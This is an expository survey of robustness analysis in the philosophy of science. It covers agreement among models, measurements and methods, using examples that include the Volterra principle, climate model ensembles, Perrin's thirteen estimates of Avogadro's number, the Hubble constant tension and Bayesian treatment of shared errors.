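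This reply removes the objection that a model with a false assumption has no chance of being right. But someone then has to show that each model is adequate for the question at hand. We can check a thermometer in melting ice before using it elsewhere. A model of a biocide's effects needs a similar record of success on cases with known answers.

### Learning something that was always certain

Brian McLoone, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober (2025) raised a more technical problem in *The epistemic status of derivational robustness*. According to Lehtinen, they argue that existing accounts of confirmation by robustness condition on tautologies, statements that are true as a matter of logic. "The crowded model implies the Volterra principle" is such a statement. It means only that one set of equations has a certain consequence, not that any lake fits the model.

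In standard probability theory, every logical truth has a probability of 1. If T is a logical truth and H is any hypothesis, then

P(H given T) = P(H and T) / P(T) = P(H) / 1 = P(H)

Like a reading from the jammed thermometer, learning T therefore changes no credence. A reasoner who follows these rules perfectly is logically omniscient, that is, already certain of every logical truth. They would know every model's consequences in advance and have no use for robustness analysis.

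Real modellers are not like this. A person who has not checked whether 7,919 is prime can reasonably bet on it at some odds, although arithmetic settles the answer. McLoone, Orzack and Sober invite non-standard approaches to probability, and Lehtinen offers one. It consists of two rules about a result R and an ingredient X of a model:

- **Derivational confirmation:** if someone derives R from a set of ingredients that includes X, and nobody has used that exact set to derive R before, confidence in the link between X and R should rise.
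- **Derivational disconfirmation:** if someone derives R without X, confidence in that link should fall, possibly to zero.

Lehtinen writes this confidence as p(R|X), which normally means the probability of R given that X is true. He uses it to mean roughly how likely X is to be necessary for deriving R. This lets him assign a value even when X is known to be false, where the usual formula would divide by zero.

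Suppose Volterra's original derivation uses negative coupling and assumes that prey cannot hide, that predators do not crowd one another, and that the biocide removes a fixed proportion of each species. A later modeller lets the prey hide and gets the same result. Under the disconfirmation rule, the assumption about hiding is no longer a possible explanation. Confidence in the coupling, which appears in both derivations, rises under the confirmation rule.

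A simplified calculation shows how much this can achieve. Suppose exactly one of the four ingredients is responsible for the result, and a modeller gives the coupling a probability of 0.4 and each of the three idealizations 0.2. Ruling out the assumption about hiding raises the coupling to 0.5 and each of the two remaining idealizations to 0.25. The probability that some idealization is responsible falls from 0.6 to 0.5, but each remaining idealization is now more likely to be responsible than before. Lehtinen accepts that the rule raises confidence in them too, until somebody derives the result without them.

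The rules apply only if at least one of the discarded assumptions was a serious candidate for what the result depends on, because ruling out something nobody suspected teaches very little. This also prevents cheating by adding irrelevant assumptions. Someone could add "the moon is made of green cheese" to a model and derive the same result from a technically new set of assumptions, but the addition earns no credit under the second rule because the result follows without it. Repeating a derivation also adds nothing, although repeating an experiment can. The gain is largest when confidence in the core is low and the discarded assumptions looked important, and it shrinks with each new success.

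Lehtinen also uses these conditions to argue against Jonah Schupbach's account of robustness as the elimination of rival explanations. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) examines the limits of that account from another direction. In *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, Lehtinen had already accepted Harris's criticism of the independence condition that Lehtinen, Kuorikoski and Marchionni proposed in 2010. He maintained that each successful variation still brings some benefit, and that modellers need to deal with every false assumption only if they want high confidence in a result.

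The rules do explain why a reasonable person might learn from a derivation, but the stronger form of the disconfirmation rule is easy to misuse. A modeller who derives the Volterra principle while allowing weak crowding among predators can correctly conclude from the rule that the derivation does not need the assumption of no crowding. It would be a mistake to conclude that crowding makes no difference, since strong crowding reverses the result. The modeller has replaced "no crowding" with "not much crowding", and the new assumption also needs testing. Lehtinen himself describes the principle as only somewhat robust to changes in this assumption.

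### From derivations to observations

Lehtinen calls the gain from new derivations non-empirical confirmation, because it strengthens the link between the core and the result without adding any observations. He agrees with Orzack and Sober that robustness does not change how strongly a given observation directly supports the result. Empirical confirmation has to come indirectly, through observations that bear on some part of the models.

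Suppose a biologist gives even odds to the core claim that predators and prey control each other's numbers in a certain sea. The biologist thinks the Volterra principle has a probability of 0.6 of holding there if the core claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. Catch records show that predators increased after fishing stopped. The biologist thinks such records have a probability of 0.9 if the principle holds and 0.3 if it does not. The records then have a probability of 0.66 if the core claim is true and 0.48 if it is false, which raises the biologist's credence in the core claim from 50% to 58%.

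Now the biologist learns that the principle still holds under several changes of model, and raises the probability that it holds, given the core, from 0.6 to 0.8. The same records now have a probability of 0.78 if the core is true, and the credence in the core rises to 62% instead of 58%. Robustness has made the records stronger evidence for the core, although the increase is modest and would be zero without any records.

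This example treats the records as new evidence. Lehtinen also wants to cover old evidence, which scientists already knew when they made the derivation, and he gives it a probability of 1. In standard probability theory, evidence that is certain is also certain given the core, so a better derivation could not raise its probability. His argument therefore again needs reasoners who are not logically omniscient, and a nonstandard way of assigning probabilities. He presents this part as a preliminary outline and says that the conclusions hold only if one accepts the two rules.

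McLoone separately objects that if every model in a set contains a component known to be false, the conjunction of that component with the core has a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Lehtinen answers that modellers often have reasons to think a false component is unnecessary before anyone derives the result without it. This is plausible for the assumption that a population varies smoothly, but less so for idealizations whose effects nobody understands, which are the ones modellers most need help with.

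### What agreement among climate models supports

Climate science is a harder test than fish in a single sea, because nobody can observe the climate of 2100 in time to check the models. The models all include an increase in the warming effect of carbon dioxide, but they represent clouds, ice and other processes differently. Elisabeth Lloyd, a philosopher of science, has argued since 2010 that the models' agreement helps to confirm them. The robust theorem is that, other things being equal, more carbon dioxide raises the Earth's average surface temperature.

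Lloyd's argument relies on varied evidence for the models as well as on their agreement. As Lehtinen describes it, a climate model can have evidence for its core, for its auxiliary assumptions, for its results, and for the link between the core and the results. Measurements of past emissions support the core, studies of clouds support the way a model represents them, and temperature records support its account of past warming. Lloyd holds that this variety strengthens the case for the whole family of models.

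A critic can answer that much of this evidence doesn't depend on agreement, since temperature records that match one climate model's output would support that model whether or not any others agreed. Lehtinen therefore asks what the agreement itself contributes. His main answer is that it helps connect models' success with the past to their projections. One model might match past warming because of how it handles clouds but project future warming for some other reason, so its past success would be little evidence for its projection. If models that treat clouds differently all reproduce past warming and project more, it becomes more likely that carbon dioxide is responsible for both results. The temperature records then lend some support to the projection.

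This requires both results to be robust, and it also affects which evidence counts. Lehtinen argues that if only some of the models treat clouds in a certain way, evidence for that treatment does not support the shared result through robustness, since the other models reach the result without that treatment. Ryan O'Loughlin and Dan Li defended the relevance of such evidence in 2022. Lehtinen agrees that it matters to how far we should trust the result overall, and that any content the different treatments share can still gain support.

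Some of the best evidence from climate models comes from control runs, in which climate scientists leave out the added carbon dioxide but keep natural influences such as variations in sunlight. These runs typically fail to reproduce the observed warming of about 1 °C. If the models had warmed just as much without the added carbon dioxide, their agreement would have been no reason to blame it for the warming. Scientists vary the auxiliary assumptions to find out which ones the result doesn't need, and remove the core assumption, here the added carbon dioxide, to find out whether the result depends on it.

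Wendy Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, asked when agreement among models makes a prediction likely to be true, significantly increases confidence in it, or makes the evidence for it more secure. She concluded that the climate models of the time did not meet the conditions she examined. Agreement would make a prediction likely to be true if at least one of the models were likely to be right about it, as Orzack and Sober had allowed. One way to ensure this would be to build a set of models that covers the serious possibilities. But existing sets, called ensembles, are made up of whatever models research centres have built, and each centre was usually trying to build the best model it could.

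Suppose that ten climate models, each built as its group's best attempt, project between 2 and 4 degrees of warming. This range does not show that 5 degrees is unlikely, because perhaps no group tried the combination of assumptions that would produce it. Some climate scientists systematically vary the uncertain parameters within one model, which covers more of these combinations but leaves the model's structure unchanged.

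Lloyd and Parker disagree less than it may seem, because the strength of the case depends on the prediction. Laboratory measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, temperature records and the control runs all support the claim that the gas warms the planet, so the claim would still be well supported without any one ensemble. For the change in summer rainfall in a single river valley, there may be little evidence apart from the models, and agreement among models that were not chosen to cover the range of possibilities is then a weak basis for building a dam.

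## Wimsatt's extension to measurement and perception

Levins wrote about agreement among models. In a 1981 paper, Wimsatt extended the idea to agreement between senses, instruments, experiments, psychological tests and mathematical derivations, which he treated as instances of one thing. He called something robust if it is invariant, meaning that it comes out the same, across several ways of reaching it that are at least partly independent. The psychologist Donald Campbell had already called this kind of cross-checking triangulation, a word from surveying. Wimsatt's broader idea can cover the evidence that carbon dioxide warms the planet, much of which comes from laboratories and thermometers. *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012) reprints his paper alongside his later thoughts on it.

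Wimsatt described a procedure with four parts:

1. Analyse a variety of independent ways to derive, identify or measure something.
2. Look for what stays the same in their results.
3. Work out how far this invariance extends and what it depends on.
4. Explain any cases where it fails.

A straight stick standing half in water illustrates the procedure. Sight and touch both indicate a single stick with its dry end in the same place, but the stick looks bent at the surface and feels straight. The two senses agree again when someone pulls the stick out, so the disagreement depends on the water. Light changes direction as it leaves the water, which makes the stick look bent but doesn't affect how it feels. This explanation settles the stick's shape, and we also learn something about vision from it.

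The last part matters because a real object can fail to be invariant. To sharpen satellite pictures of Mars, scientists used a program that combined many images, so that random specks averaged out and the planet's fixed features became clearer. The moon Deimos was in a different place in each image, so the program removed it along with the noise. The scientists knew that Deimos existed and adjusted the program to recover it. Otherwise, they might have dismissed it as an artefact.

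Wimsatt also applied the idea to reasoning. Suppose each step of an argument has a 5% chance of containing a mistake. A ten-step argument then has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6, of being free of mistakes. If three such arguments support the same conclusion and fail independently, the probability that all three contain a mistake is 0.4³, or about 0.06. Wimsatt therefore preferred theories in which scientists can derive the important laws in several ways. Tidier systems derive everything from a few axioms, but this makes the chains of reasoning longer and leaves fewer alternatives when one fails.

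### Reliability and reality

Wimsatt called robustness a criterion for "the reality or trustworthiness" of a thing, which combines two uses. Agreement between methods is a test of reliability because it suggests that a result does not come from a fault in one of them. For example, we see the edges of a table where we also feel them, and few illusions could mislead both senses in the same way. Agreement also serves as a criterion of reality, since it is supposed to show that the table exists.

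The claim about reality is stronger because it also requires knowing what the methods are detecting. If three thermometers agree that a patient has a fever, the reading is probably reliable. But a doctor who believed that fevers come from an excess of some bodily humour could not take their agreement as evidence that the humour exists. The criterion can be too strict as well. Wimsatt suggested that seventeenth-century philosophers located shape in objects and colour in the observer because we can detect shape by sight and touch but colour only by sight. We may have only one way to detect something just because of the senses or instruments we happen to have.

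One of Wimsatt's own examples relies on a finding that later studies have mostly failed to replicate. Martha McClintock reported in 1971 that the menstrual cycles of 135 women in college dormitories had become synchronized within 17 groups, each made up of women who spent the most time together. If so, an observer could identify a woman's group from either her cycle or her social contacts, and Wimsatt, following Campbell, took this as a sign that the groups were real. Friends in a dormitory do form groups, but their cycles probably never provided a second way to detect them.

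### Twelve models with the same faults

Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems if the supposedly independent methods share a fault that nobody has noticed. Wimsatt's example of this illusory robustness is the debate about group selection, the idea that a trait can spread because groups that have it do better than other groups, even if it harms the individuals who carry it. Most leading theorists thought that group selection rarely mattered, and twelve mathematical models seemed to support them, because almost all implied that it would have large effects only under conditions that seldom occur in nature.

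The biologist Michael Wade then tested group selection on laboratory populations of flour beetles. Group selection was strong enough to overwhelm individual selection in the opposite direction under a wide range of conditions. Wade went back to the models and found five unrealistic assumptions in them. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. Each assumption on its own made group selection look weaker.

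One of these assumptions was, in effect, that groups mix thoroughly before new groups form. Suppose that 80% of one group and 20% of another have a helpful trait. If both contribute equally to a common pool of founders, every new group starts at around 50%, which leaves hardly any differences for group selection to act on. Another assumption was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how many new groups they produce, although differences in reproduction have a much greater effect. The modellers also commonly assumed that the trait depends on a single gene and that group selection always opposes individual selection.

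Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so prejudice could not explain the pattern. Wimsatt blamed a habit of thinking of groups as mere collections of individuals, which made it easy to oversimplify how groups are structured and how they reproduce. He recommended checking a model's assumptions from one level up, in this case by asking what matters for whole groups. Wade's beetle experiments undermine the twelve models as evidence that group selection is not often important in the wild, though they do not establish how often it is. Another model with the same assumptions would not have added any evidence.

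### Woodward's four kinds of robustness

Wimsatt grouped many practices together because he thought that they all separate the real from the illusory. Woodward (2006), in *Some varieties of robustness*, distinguishes four notions and warns against using the reasons for valuing one to support another:

- Inferential robustness: a conclusion drawn from one set of data survives changes in the assumptions behind the analysis.
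- Derivational robustness: a result follows from several sets of modelling assumptions, as the Volterra principle does.
- Measurement robustness: different ways of measuring a quantity give the same value, like the three thermometers in the bath.
- Causal robustness: a relationship continues to hold when other things change, which helps to distinguish causes from correlations. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but not if someone moves the needle by hand.

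The argument for measurement robustness assumes that the instruments have separate faults, but different analyses of one data set share all the faults of the data. If a survey missed everyone without a telephone, any statistical method applied to its results will lack data on those people. The analyses also make competing assumptions, and at most one set of them can be entirely correct. According to Houkes and Vaesen, Woodward argued that inferential robustness justifies belief only if the analyst has tried a complete set of assumptions, which is practically impossible.

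A correct conclusion can lack inferential robustness. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients. The drug may look harmful until the analysis accounts for how ill the patients were before treatment. The conclusion that the drug helps then rightly depends on including that variable. Kuorikoski and colleagues accept a similar point about statistical models in economics, where even a true model may give different results once someone adds or removes variables. They deny that this counts against derivational robustness, which Woodward also thought could not make a conclusion more credible.

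Causal robustness is a feature of a relationship in the world, whereas the other three concern how people find things out. A drug that works only in people with a rare gene has a fragile effect, but several independent trials on such people could still provide robust evidence of that effect.

Dethier argues that rivalry between models does not make their agreement worthless, because incompatible models can both be right about the result in question. Newton's physics and general relativity, for example, contradict each other, yet both predict many phenomena with great accuracy. Dethier also thinks that the same rules should apply to models and experiments, and that philosophers have exaggerated the difference by comparing the best experimental cases with the weakest modelling ones. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, also draws on accounts of experiments to defend a fallible form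 of robustness analysis for models, but concludes from fishery biology that its use may be limited. Even if the same rules apply, modellers still have to show that their models have separate faults, which the success of thermometers does not establish.

### Thirteen estimates of Avogadro's number

Avogadro's number is the number of molecules in a mole of a substance, such as 32 grams of oxygen. At the start of the twentieth century, some scientists still doubted that molecules existed. The French physicist Jean Perrin answered them by estimating the number in many different ways, and philosophers often cite his work as the best example of measurement robustness.

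In one method, Perrin suspended tiny grains of resin in water and counted them at different heights under a microscope. Gravity pulls the grains down, but collisions with water molecules keep them from all settling at the bottom, so they thin out with height as the atmosphere does. With rounded figures close to Perrin's, the number of grains halves every 0.03 millimetres, while the number of oxygen molecules at the same temperature would halve about every 5.4 kilometres. The second distance is 180 million times the first, so a grain's effective mass (its mass minus that of the water it displaces) must be 180 million times the mass of an oxygen molecule. If the grain's effective mass is 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ grams, the molecule's mass is about 4.6 × 10⁻²³ grams, and 32 grams of oxygen contain about 7 × 10²³ molecules.

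Radioactivity provided a very different method. Radium gives off alpha particles, which turn into helium atoms. Physicists could count the particles and separately measure how much helium gas the radium produced, which told them how many atoms a given amount of gas contains. Perrin's 1913 book *Les Atomes* lists thirteen estimates in all:

| Source of the estimate | Molecules per mole, in units of 10²² |
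| --- | --- |
| Viscosity of gases | 62 |
| Suspended grains: height, displacement, rotation, diffusion | 68.3, 68.8, 65, 69 |
| Scattered light: fluids near their critical point, the blue sky | 75, 60 |
| Spectrum of heat radiation | 64 |
| Charge on small spheres in a gas | 68 |
| Radioactivity: charge, helium produced, radium lost, energy | 62.5, 64, 71, 60 |

If matter were not made of molecules, there would be no reason for grains in water and helium from radium to give similar estimates of the number of molecules. The estimates could easily have differed by a factor of a thousand, but the highest is only 25% above the lowest. A sceptic could object that the methods relied on theories that already assumed molecules. Dethier points out, for example, that Perrin could use the wandering of the grains only because Einstein had worked out how it relates to the energy of the surrounding molecules.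 But this assumption does not guarantee that thirteen calculations will give similar results.

Perrin's results supported the existence of molecules much better than they supported any precise value for the number, although existence is usually harder to establish. The thirteen estimates average 66 in the table's units, about 10% above the modern value of 60.2, and eleven of them are too high.

### Calibration

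The philosopher Robert Hudson argues that Perrin's numerical argument was a form of calibration and did not rely on agreement. In calibration, a scientist uses a result that is already trustworthy to check another method. For instance, a laboratory can check a new balance by putting a standard weight on it, without comparing it to a varied set of other balances.

Hudson made a related argument about mesosomes, bag-shaped structures that biologists saw in bacteria under electron microscopes. Mesosomes had appeared in samples prepared in several ways, but biologists later concluded that the preparation had created them. Nicolas Rasmussen used the case to argue that agreement between methods can support an error. Sylvia Culp defended robustness but required that the methods depend on different background theories. Hudson held that the biologists had worked out which preparation methods were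 reliable and trusted those, rather than relying on agreement between methods.

Calibration explains much of what scientists do, but it requires a standard. Campbell complained that psychologists can check their tests only against other flawed measures. Regnault had the same problem with thermometers at high temperatures, since nobody knew the true temperature. When there is no standard, comparing several imperfect methods may be the only way to get one. Wimsatt also listed calibration among the uses of robustness analysis, because a mismatch between two instruments can reveal how one is biased.

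However, the two strategies can interfere with each other. In a chapter of the volume edited by Soler and colleagues, Stegenga cites William Bechtel's point that scientists often calibrate new techniques against existing ones. If they adjust a new method until it matches an old one, the match is no longer independent evidence for either. Calibration also spreads any error in the standard to the new method. For example, Perrin's estimate from the heights of the grains was 13% too high, and adjusting his other methods to fit it would have made most of them less accurate.

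### Conflicting values of the Hubble constant

The Hubble constant is the rate at which the universe is expanding today. Astronomers state it in kilometres per second per megaparsec (about 3.26 million light years). A value of 70 means that galaxies recede 70 kilometres per second faster for every additional megaparsec of distance.

One way to estimate the constant uses the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe. Cosmologists combine the pattern in this radiation with their standard model of the universe to calculate how fast the universe should be expanding now. Another way uses a ladder of distances. Astronomers measure the nearest steps by geometry. They then use Cepheids, stars whose brightness they can work out from how quickly the stars pulsate, to find the distances of galaxies where type Ia supernovae have occurred. These stellar explosions are bright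 enough to extend the ladder much further.

| Method | Hubble constant | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microwave background | 67.4 | ± 0.5 |
| Cepheids | 74.0 | ± 1.4 |
| Gravitational lensing | 73.3 | about ± 1.8 |
| Mira variables (pulsating red stars) | 73.3 | ± 3.9 |
| Megamasers (microwave beams near galactic centres) | 73.9 | ± 3.0 |
| Red giants | 69.8 | ± 0.8 (statistical only) |

Gueguen (2022) discusses these values, most of them from 2019, in *A Crack in the Track of the Hubble Constant*. The values from the background radiation and the Cepheids differ by more than four times their combined error. Several other methods that use the nearby universe also gave values above 73, and many cosmologists concluded that their standard model was in crisis. They argued that a single mistake could not affect such different methods, and that several separate mistakes were unlikely to raise all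 the results by the same amount. Gueguen recognizes this as Wimsatt's form of argument, although the cosmologists did not call it robustness.

Gueguen thinks astronomers applied robustness analysis too early. Agreement among local methods can reveal a fault in the cosmological model only after astronomers have searched thoroughly for errors in each method. The new methods had small samples. The megamaser project used only four galaxies, one of which is also a starting point for the Cepheid and red giant ladders. The uncertainties were also large, so the Mira and megamaser results were individually only about 1.5 and 2 standard errors away from the cosmic microwave background value.

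Gravitational lensing seemed to offer the best independent check on the Cepheids, because it needs no distance ladder. A massive galaxy bends the light of a more distant object into several images. When the object flickers, the images flicker at different times. The delays depend on both the Hubble constant and the distribution of mass within the galaxy, which astronomers had assumed to follow a simple pattern. Without that assumption, the error of the original result rose from 2% to 8%. A later analysis with more lenses and weaker assumptions gave 67.4, with an error of three to four units. This matches the background value, but the error is too large to rule out the Cepheid value.

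Comparing red giants with Cepheids offers a different way to look for errors. Red giants are old stars in the quiet outskirts of galaxies, whereas Cepheids are young stars in crowded, dusty regions. Both methods rely on a distance ladder that ends with supernovae, so a disagreement between them points to the stars or their calibration. Comparing two unrelated methods tells astronomers much less about where an error lies. Gueguen therefore objects to focusing exclusively on methods that are as independent as possible. Gueguen asks for enough work on known and possible errors to make it unlikely that they explain the gap. This does not require certainty, which cosmologists could argue is impossible because no search for unknown errors is ever complete.

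### Combining methods that disagree

Stegenga argues that methods often conflict and that robustness gives no guidance when they do. His example is how influenza spreads. Many clinicians believed that it spreads only at close range, because outbreaks rarely cover large distances and nurses and doctors seldom catch it without close contact. Other experts thought that it could travel through the air, citing mathematical models, experiments in which prisoners inhaled the virus through filters, and a grounded aeroplane on which one passenger infected many others. More research of different kinds might just add to the disagreement.

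There is also no agreed rule for weighing such evidence. In principle, one could multiply the odds of each hypothesis by the likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, but Stegenga replies that the necessary probabilities are often impossible to determine. Nobody knows, for example, how probable the pattern of infections on the aeroplane would be if influenza spread only at close range. When observations are uncertain, a common Bayesian rule can also give different answers depending on the order of the observations. Treating each observation as a fixed likelihood ratio avoids this problem, but still requires values for the ratios.

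The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because a virus that usually spreads at close range might still travel through the air of a crowded cabin over several hours. Stegenga also gives little evidence of how often methods conflict in science, and he accepts that agreement is valuable when it occurs. His objection is strongest against the advice to collect more varied evidence and wait for it to agree.

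When methods disagree, scientists following Wimsatt's procedure try to find out why. If two instruments are detecting the same object, any difference between their results must come from how they interact with it, and looking for the cause can improve both instruments. Wimsatt added that how much scientists can learn from a mismatch depends on how much they already know about the object and the instruments. Astronomers know a lot about how dust dims a Cepheid, whereas epidemiologists comparing an aeroplane cabin with a hospital ward may not know which differences matter.

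## How much agreement is worth when sources share errors

Disagreement between methods alerts scientists to an error, but when methods agree, scientists may not think to look for faults the methods share, like those in the twelve models of group selection. If they suspect a shared fault, they can use probability theory to work out how much it would reduce the value of the agreement, though not to find the fault itself.

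### Independence given the hypothesis

Suppose a doctor gives a probability of 0.5 to the hypothesis H that a patient has a certain infection. A test comes back positive with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises the probability of H to 0.8.

A second positive result may be worth less than the first. Let R₁ and R₂ stand for positive results on two tests. The tests are independent given the hypothesis if

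P(R₁ and R₂ given H) = P(R₁ given H) × P(R₂ given H)

and the same equation holds with "not H" in place of H. In other words, once we know whether the patient has the infection, the result of one test tells us nothing more about the result of the other. Both versions of the equation matter. A harmless relative of the virus might trigger both tests, for example, which would make their errors go together in patients without the infection.

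Two tests can be independent given the hypothesis without being independent outright. Before the doctor knows whether the patient has the infection, a positive result on one test raises the probability of a positive result on the other from 0.5 to 0.68, because both tests respond to the same infection.

If three tests are independent given H and all come back positive, the doctor can multiply their likelihood ratios. The result is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which raises the probability of H to 64/65, or 0.985. But if the laboratory ran only one test and sent three copies of the report, the likelihood ratio is still 4 and the probability is 0.8. A doctor who mistook the copies for separate tests would put the chance of error at 1.5% when it is really 20%.

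### A small chance of a shared reading

Usually nobody knows for certain whether sources share an error. Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that the laboratory's computer copied one result into every report, and a 90% chance that the results are independent given H. The likelihood ratio of n positive reports is then

(0.9 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.2)

| Positive reports | Ratio if certainly independent | Ratio with a 10% risk of copying | Probability of infection | Probability of copying |
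| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 10% |
| 3 | 64 | 19.9 | 0.952 | 18% |
| 4 | 256 | 20.9 | 0.954 | 21% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 18.5 | 0.949 | 25% |
| 10 | about 1 million | 8.8 | 0.898 | 51% |
| 20 | about 1 trillion | 4.5 | 0.819 | 91% |

The ratio peaks at four reports and then falls towards 4, the value of a single reading. To see why a fifth positive report lowers the doctor's confidence, consider the likelihood ratio of a new report in light of the earlier ones:

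P(new report given H and the earlier reports) / P(new report given not H and the earlier reports)

If the patient has the infection, four positive reports are not very surprising, and the probability of a fifth is about 0.84. If the patient does not have it, four separate false positives would be so unlikely that the computer has almost certainly copied one result, and the probability of a fifth positive is about 0.95. The likelihood ratio is 0.84/0.95, or about 0.88, so the fifth report counts slightly against the infection.

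Unanimity can suggest a shared error because fallible methods should sometimes disagree. Each of these tests misses one infection in five, so ten independent tests would all come back positive for only about 11% of infected patients, whereas copied reports always agree. If the tests were right 99% of the time, unanimity would be normal, and ten positive reports would raise the probability of copying only from 10% to 11%.

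A single negative report among the ten would rule out copying and raise the likelihood ratio from 8.8 to 65,536, because the example allows only complete copying or none. In a real laboratory, a contaminated batch of chemicals might spoil nine tests but not the tenth, so one negative result would be much weaker evidence against a shared error.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect for archaeological evidence, legal evidence and the tests cryptographers use to check whether a large number is prime. Such a test repeats a randomized check many times, and each repetition reduces the chance of error if the repetitions are independent. But a computer fault could affect all of them, so the chance of error cannot fall below the chance of such a fault. Gunn and colleagues found that some analyses underestimate the tests' false-negative rate by a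 factor of up to 2⁸⁰, about a trillion trillion.

The University of Adelaide's *Overwhelming evidence?* (2016), an announcement of this research, mentions an ancient Jewish law under which judges could not convict a suspect of a capital crime if they all voted guilty. The law makes sense if at least one judge would normally dissent when they consider a difficult case separately, but less so when the evidence is so clear that any competent judge would convict.

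Confidence can fall even further if the shared fault does not depend on the truth. Suppose the 10% risk is that a contaminated chemical turns every test positive, whoever the patient is. Three positive results then have a likelihood ratio of 5.2, but ten have a ratio of only 2.0, which is less than the 2.9 of a single result. As more positive results come in, the ratio approaches 1 and the doctor's confidence returns towards even odds.

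This may explain a claim that a post also called *Too good to be true*, on a Columbia University statistics blog, described as hard to believe. According to a news article about the research, as more witnesses all pick the same person from a police line-up, the chance that they are right eventually drops to that of a random guess. The post suggested that this conclusion relied heavily on an assumption of independence. In the contaminated chemical example, the ratio approaches 1 only because uncontaminated tests err often and independently. If witnesses who had a clear view of the culprit are rarely wrong, or tend to make the same mistakes, their unanimity is much weaker evidence that the police rigged the line-up.

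### Models that share a core by design

In robustness analysis, modellers deliberately give their models the same core assumption, so it is less clear what independence could mean than it is for two infection tests, which can at least come from different laboratories. Orzack and Sober pointed out that it cannot mean logical independence, because competing models contradict one another. For example, Houkes and colleagues describe a version of Schelling's model in which people can see a certain number of squares around them. At most one number can be right for a given city, so if a model with one number is true, models with other numbers are false.

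Kuorikoski and colleagues looked for independence in the tractability assumptions instead. They proposed that modellers should have no positive reason to believe that if one of these assumptions distorts the result in a certain way, another does too. Let R be the shared result. If R is true of the world, then learning that one model implies R should not change how strongly a modeller expects another model to imply it:

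P(model 2 implies R, given that R is true and model 1 implies R) = P(model 2 implies R, given that R is true)

Harris adds that the argument needs the same condition for the case where R is false. The probabilities describe what the modeller expects before doing the mathematics.

Their example comes from geographical economics, where models try to explain why industry gathers in one region. Many of these models use "iceberg" transport costs, as if part of each shipment melted on the way, so that economists don't have to model a transport industry. Costs could instead rise linearly with distance. Other models change how consumers respond to prices. All these assumptions are false, but they distort the models in different ways. Industry still gathers in one region when economies of scale are large, firms have strong market power and transport is cheap.

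Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that models with a shared core violate the condition. Suppose an economist knows that industry gathers in one region but doesn't know why. The economist then learns that a model with iceberg transport costs implies this result. A model with linear transport costs now seems more likely to imply the same result, because it shares the first model's economies of scale and mobile workers. The economist's expectation changes even if the two models share no false assumption.

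To show how measurement differs from modeling, Harris imagines a person stepping on several bathroom scales from different manufacturers, all of which show 300 pounds. The person's weight causes the readings. Someone who already knew the weight would expect every working scale to show it, and one correct reading would not change what they expected from the next. But industry gathering in one region does not cause a set of equations to imply that it does. If several models with different false assumptions agree, the truth of their shared conclusion does not by itself explain the agreement.

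Even with scales, the argument from coincidence requires that their faults be unrelated. Harris points out that Kuorikoski and colleagues rely on a proof that assumes unreliable instruments give random readings. An instrument that accurately measures the wrong thing would violate this assumption. If someone is weighed in a heavy coat, for instance, all the scales will agree on the combined weight of the person and the coat.

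Harris then tries a weaker condition, which assumes that the core causes the result in the world. Someone who knows this will already expect any model with the core to imply the result, so one success should not change their expectations much. But most models in a set also share some tractability assumptions, and one success suggests that another model with the same assumptions will succeed. Also, if at most one of two competing formulas can be adequate, the success of a model with one formula is a reason to doubt the other. Harris concludes that the weaker condition also fails in most cases, if not all.

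*Derivational Robustness and Independence* turns Harris's reasoning into a defence of robustness. If success with iceberg costs makes success with straight-line costs more likely because the models share a core, the economist has become more confident that the core matters. The paper also notes that costs rise with distance in both formulas, so agreement between the models can show that the result doesn't need either exact formula, but not that it would survive without that shared assumption. The assumption is realistic here, so relying on it may do no harm, but if it were false, the agreement could be illusory.

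Agreement between models can still be evidence when the models are not independent. Suppose a second model has a 70% chance of implying the result if the core is responsible for it and a 40% chance if not, and that these chances rise to 90% and 60% after a first model succeeds. The second success still favours the core, with a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. The first success can raise both chances without making the second worthless, as long as the chance remains higher if the core is responsible. Dethier can therefore be right that the same rules apply to models and experiments, even if the gap between the two chances is often smaller for models. Modellers still need a way to judge how large that gap is.

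### Ruling out a rival explanation

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), drops the requirement that methods be independent and asks which explanations an additional method could rule out. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from the plant *Clarkia pulchella* moving in water under his microscope. He checked that currents and evaporation were not responsible, then wondered whether the grains' unusual size and shape caused the motion. Pollen from other plants moved in the same way, which ruled out that explanation. The cause could still have been a vital force in living matter, but Brown then tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they also moved.

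These experiments were far from independent. Brown used much the same equipment throughout, so a fault in the way he suspended the particles could have misled him every time. Even so, the minerals were what he needed to test the idea of a vital force. Schupbach concludes that a new method doesn't have to be very different from the earlier ones. It has to differ in a way that can separate the hypothesis H from a rival explanation that is still standing. The new method supports H if:

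- earlier methods have detected the result, and both H and the rival would explain this
- H and the rival compete, either because they cannot both be true or because accepting one leaves nothing for the other to explain
- H strongly explains why the new method would detect the result, whereas the rival strongly explains why it would not
- the new method does detect the result.

To make "strongly explains" precise, Schupbach measures how well a hypothesis h explains a piece of evidence e:

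[P(h given e) − P(h given not e)] / [P(h given e) + P(h given not e)]

The measure runs from −1 to 1, and the third condition requires a value near 1. Together, the conditions imply that the new detection is almost certain if H is true and almost impossible if the rival is true.

Suppose that after the pollen experiments, a scientist gives a probability of 0.2 to invisible movements in the water, 0.5 to a vital force, and 0.3 to something else in the set-up, such as the lighting, and that only one of these can be true. When the minerals move, the vital force is ruled out and the other probabilities double, to 0.4 for the water and 0.6 for the set-up. The experiment strengthens the hypothesis about the water, but no more than it strengthens the remaining rival. Later physicists addressed this by changing the container, the liquid, the lighting and the way they suspended the particles.

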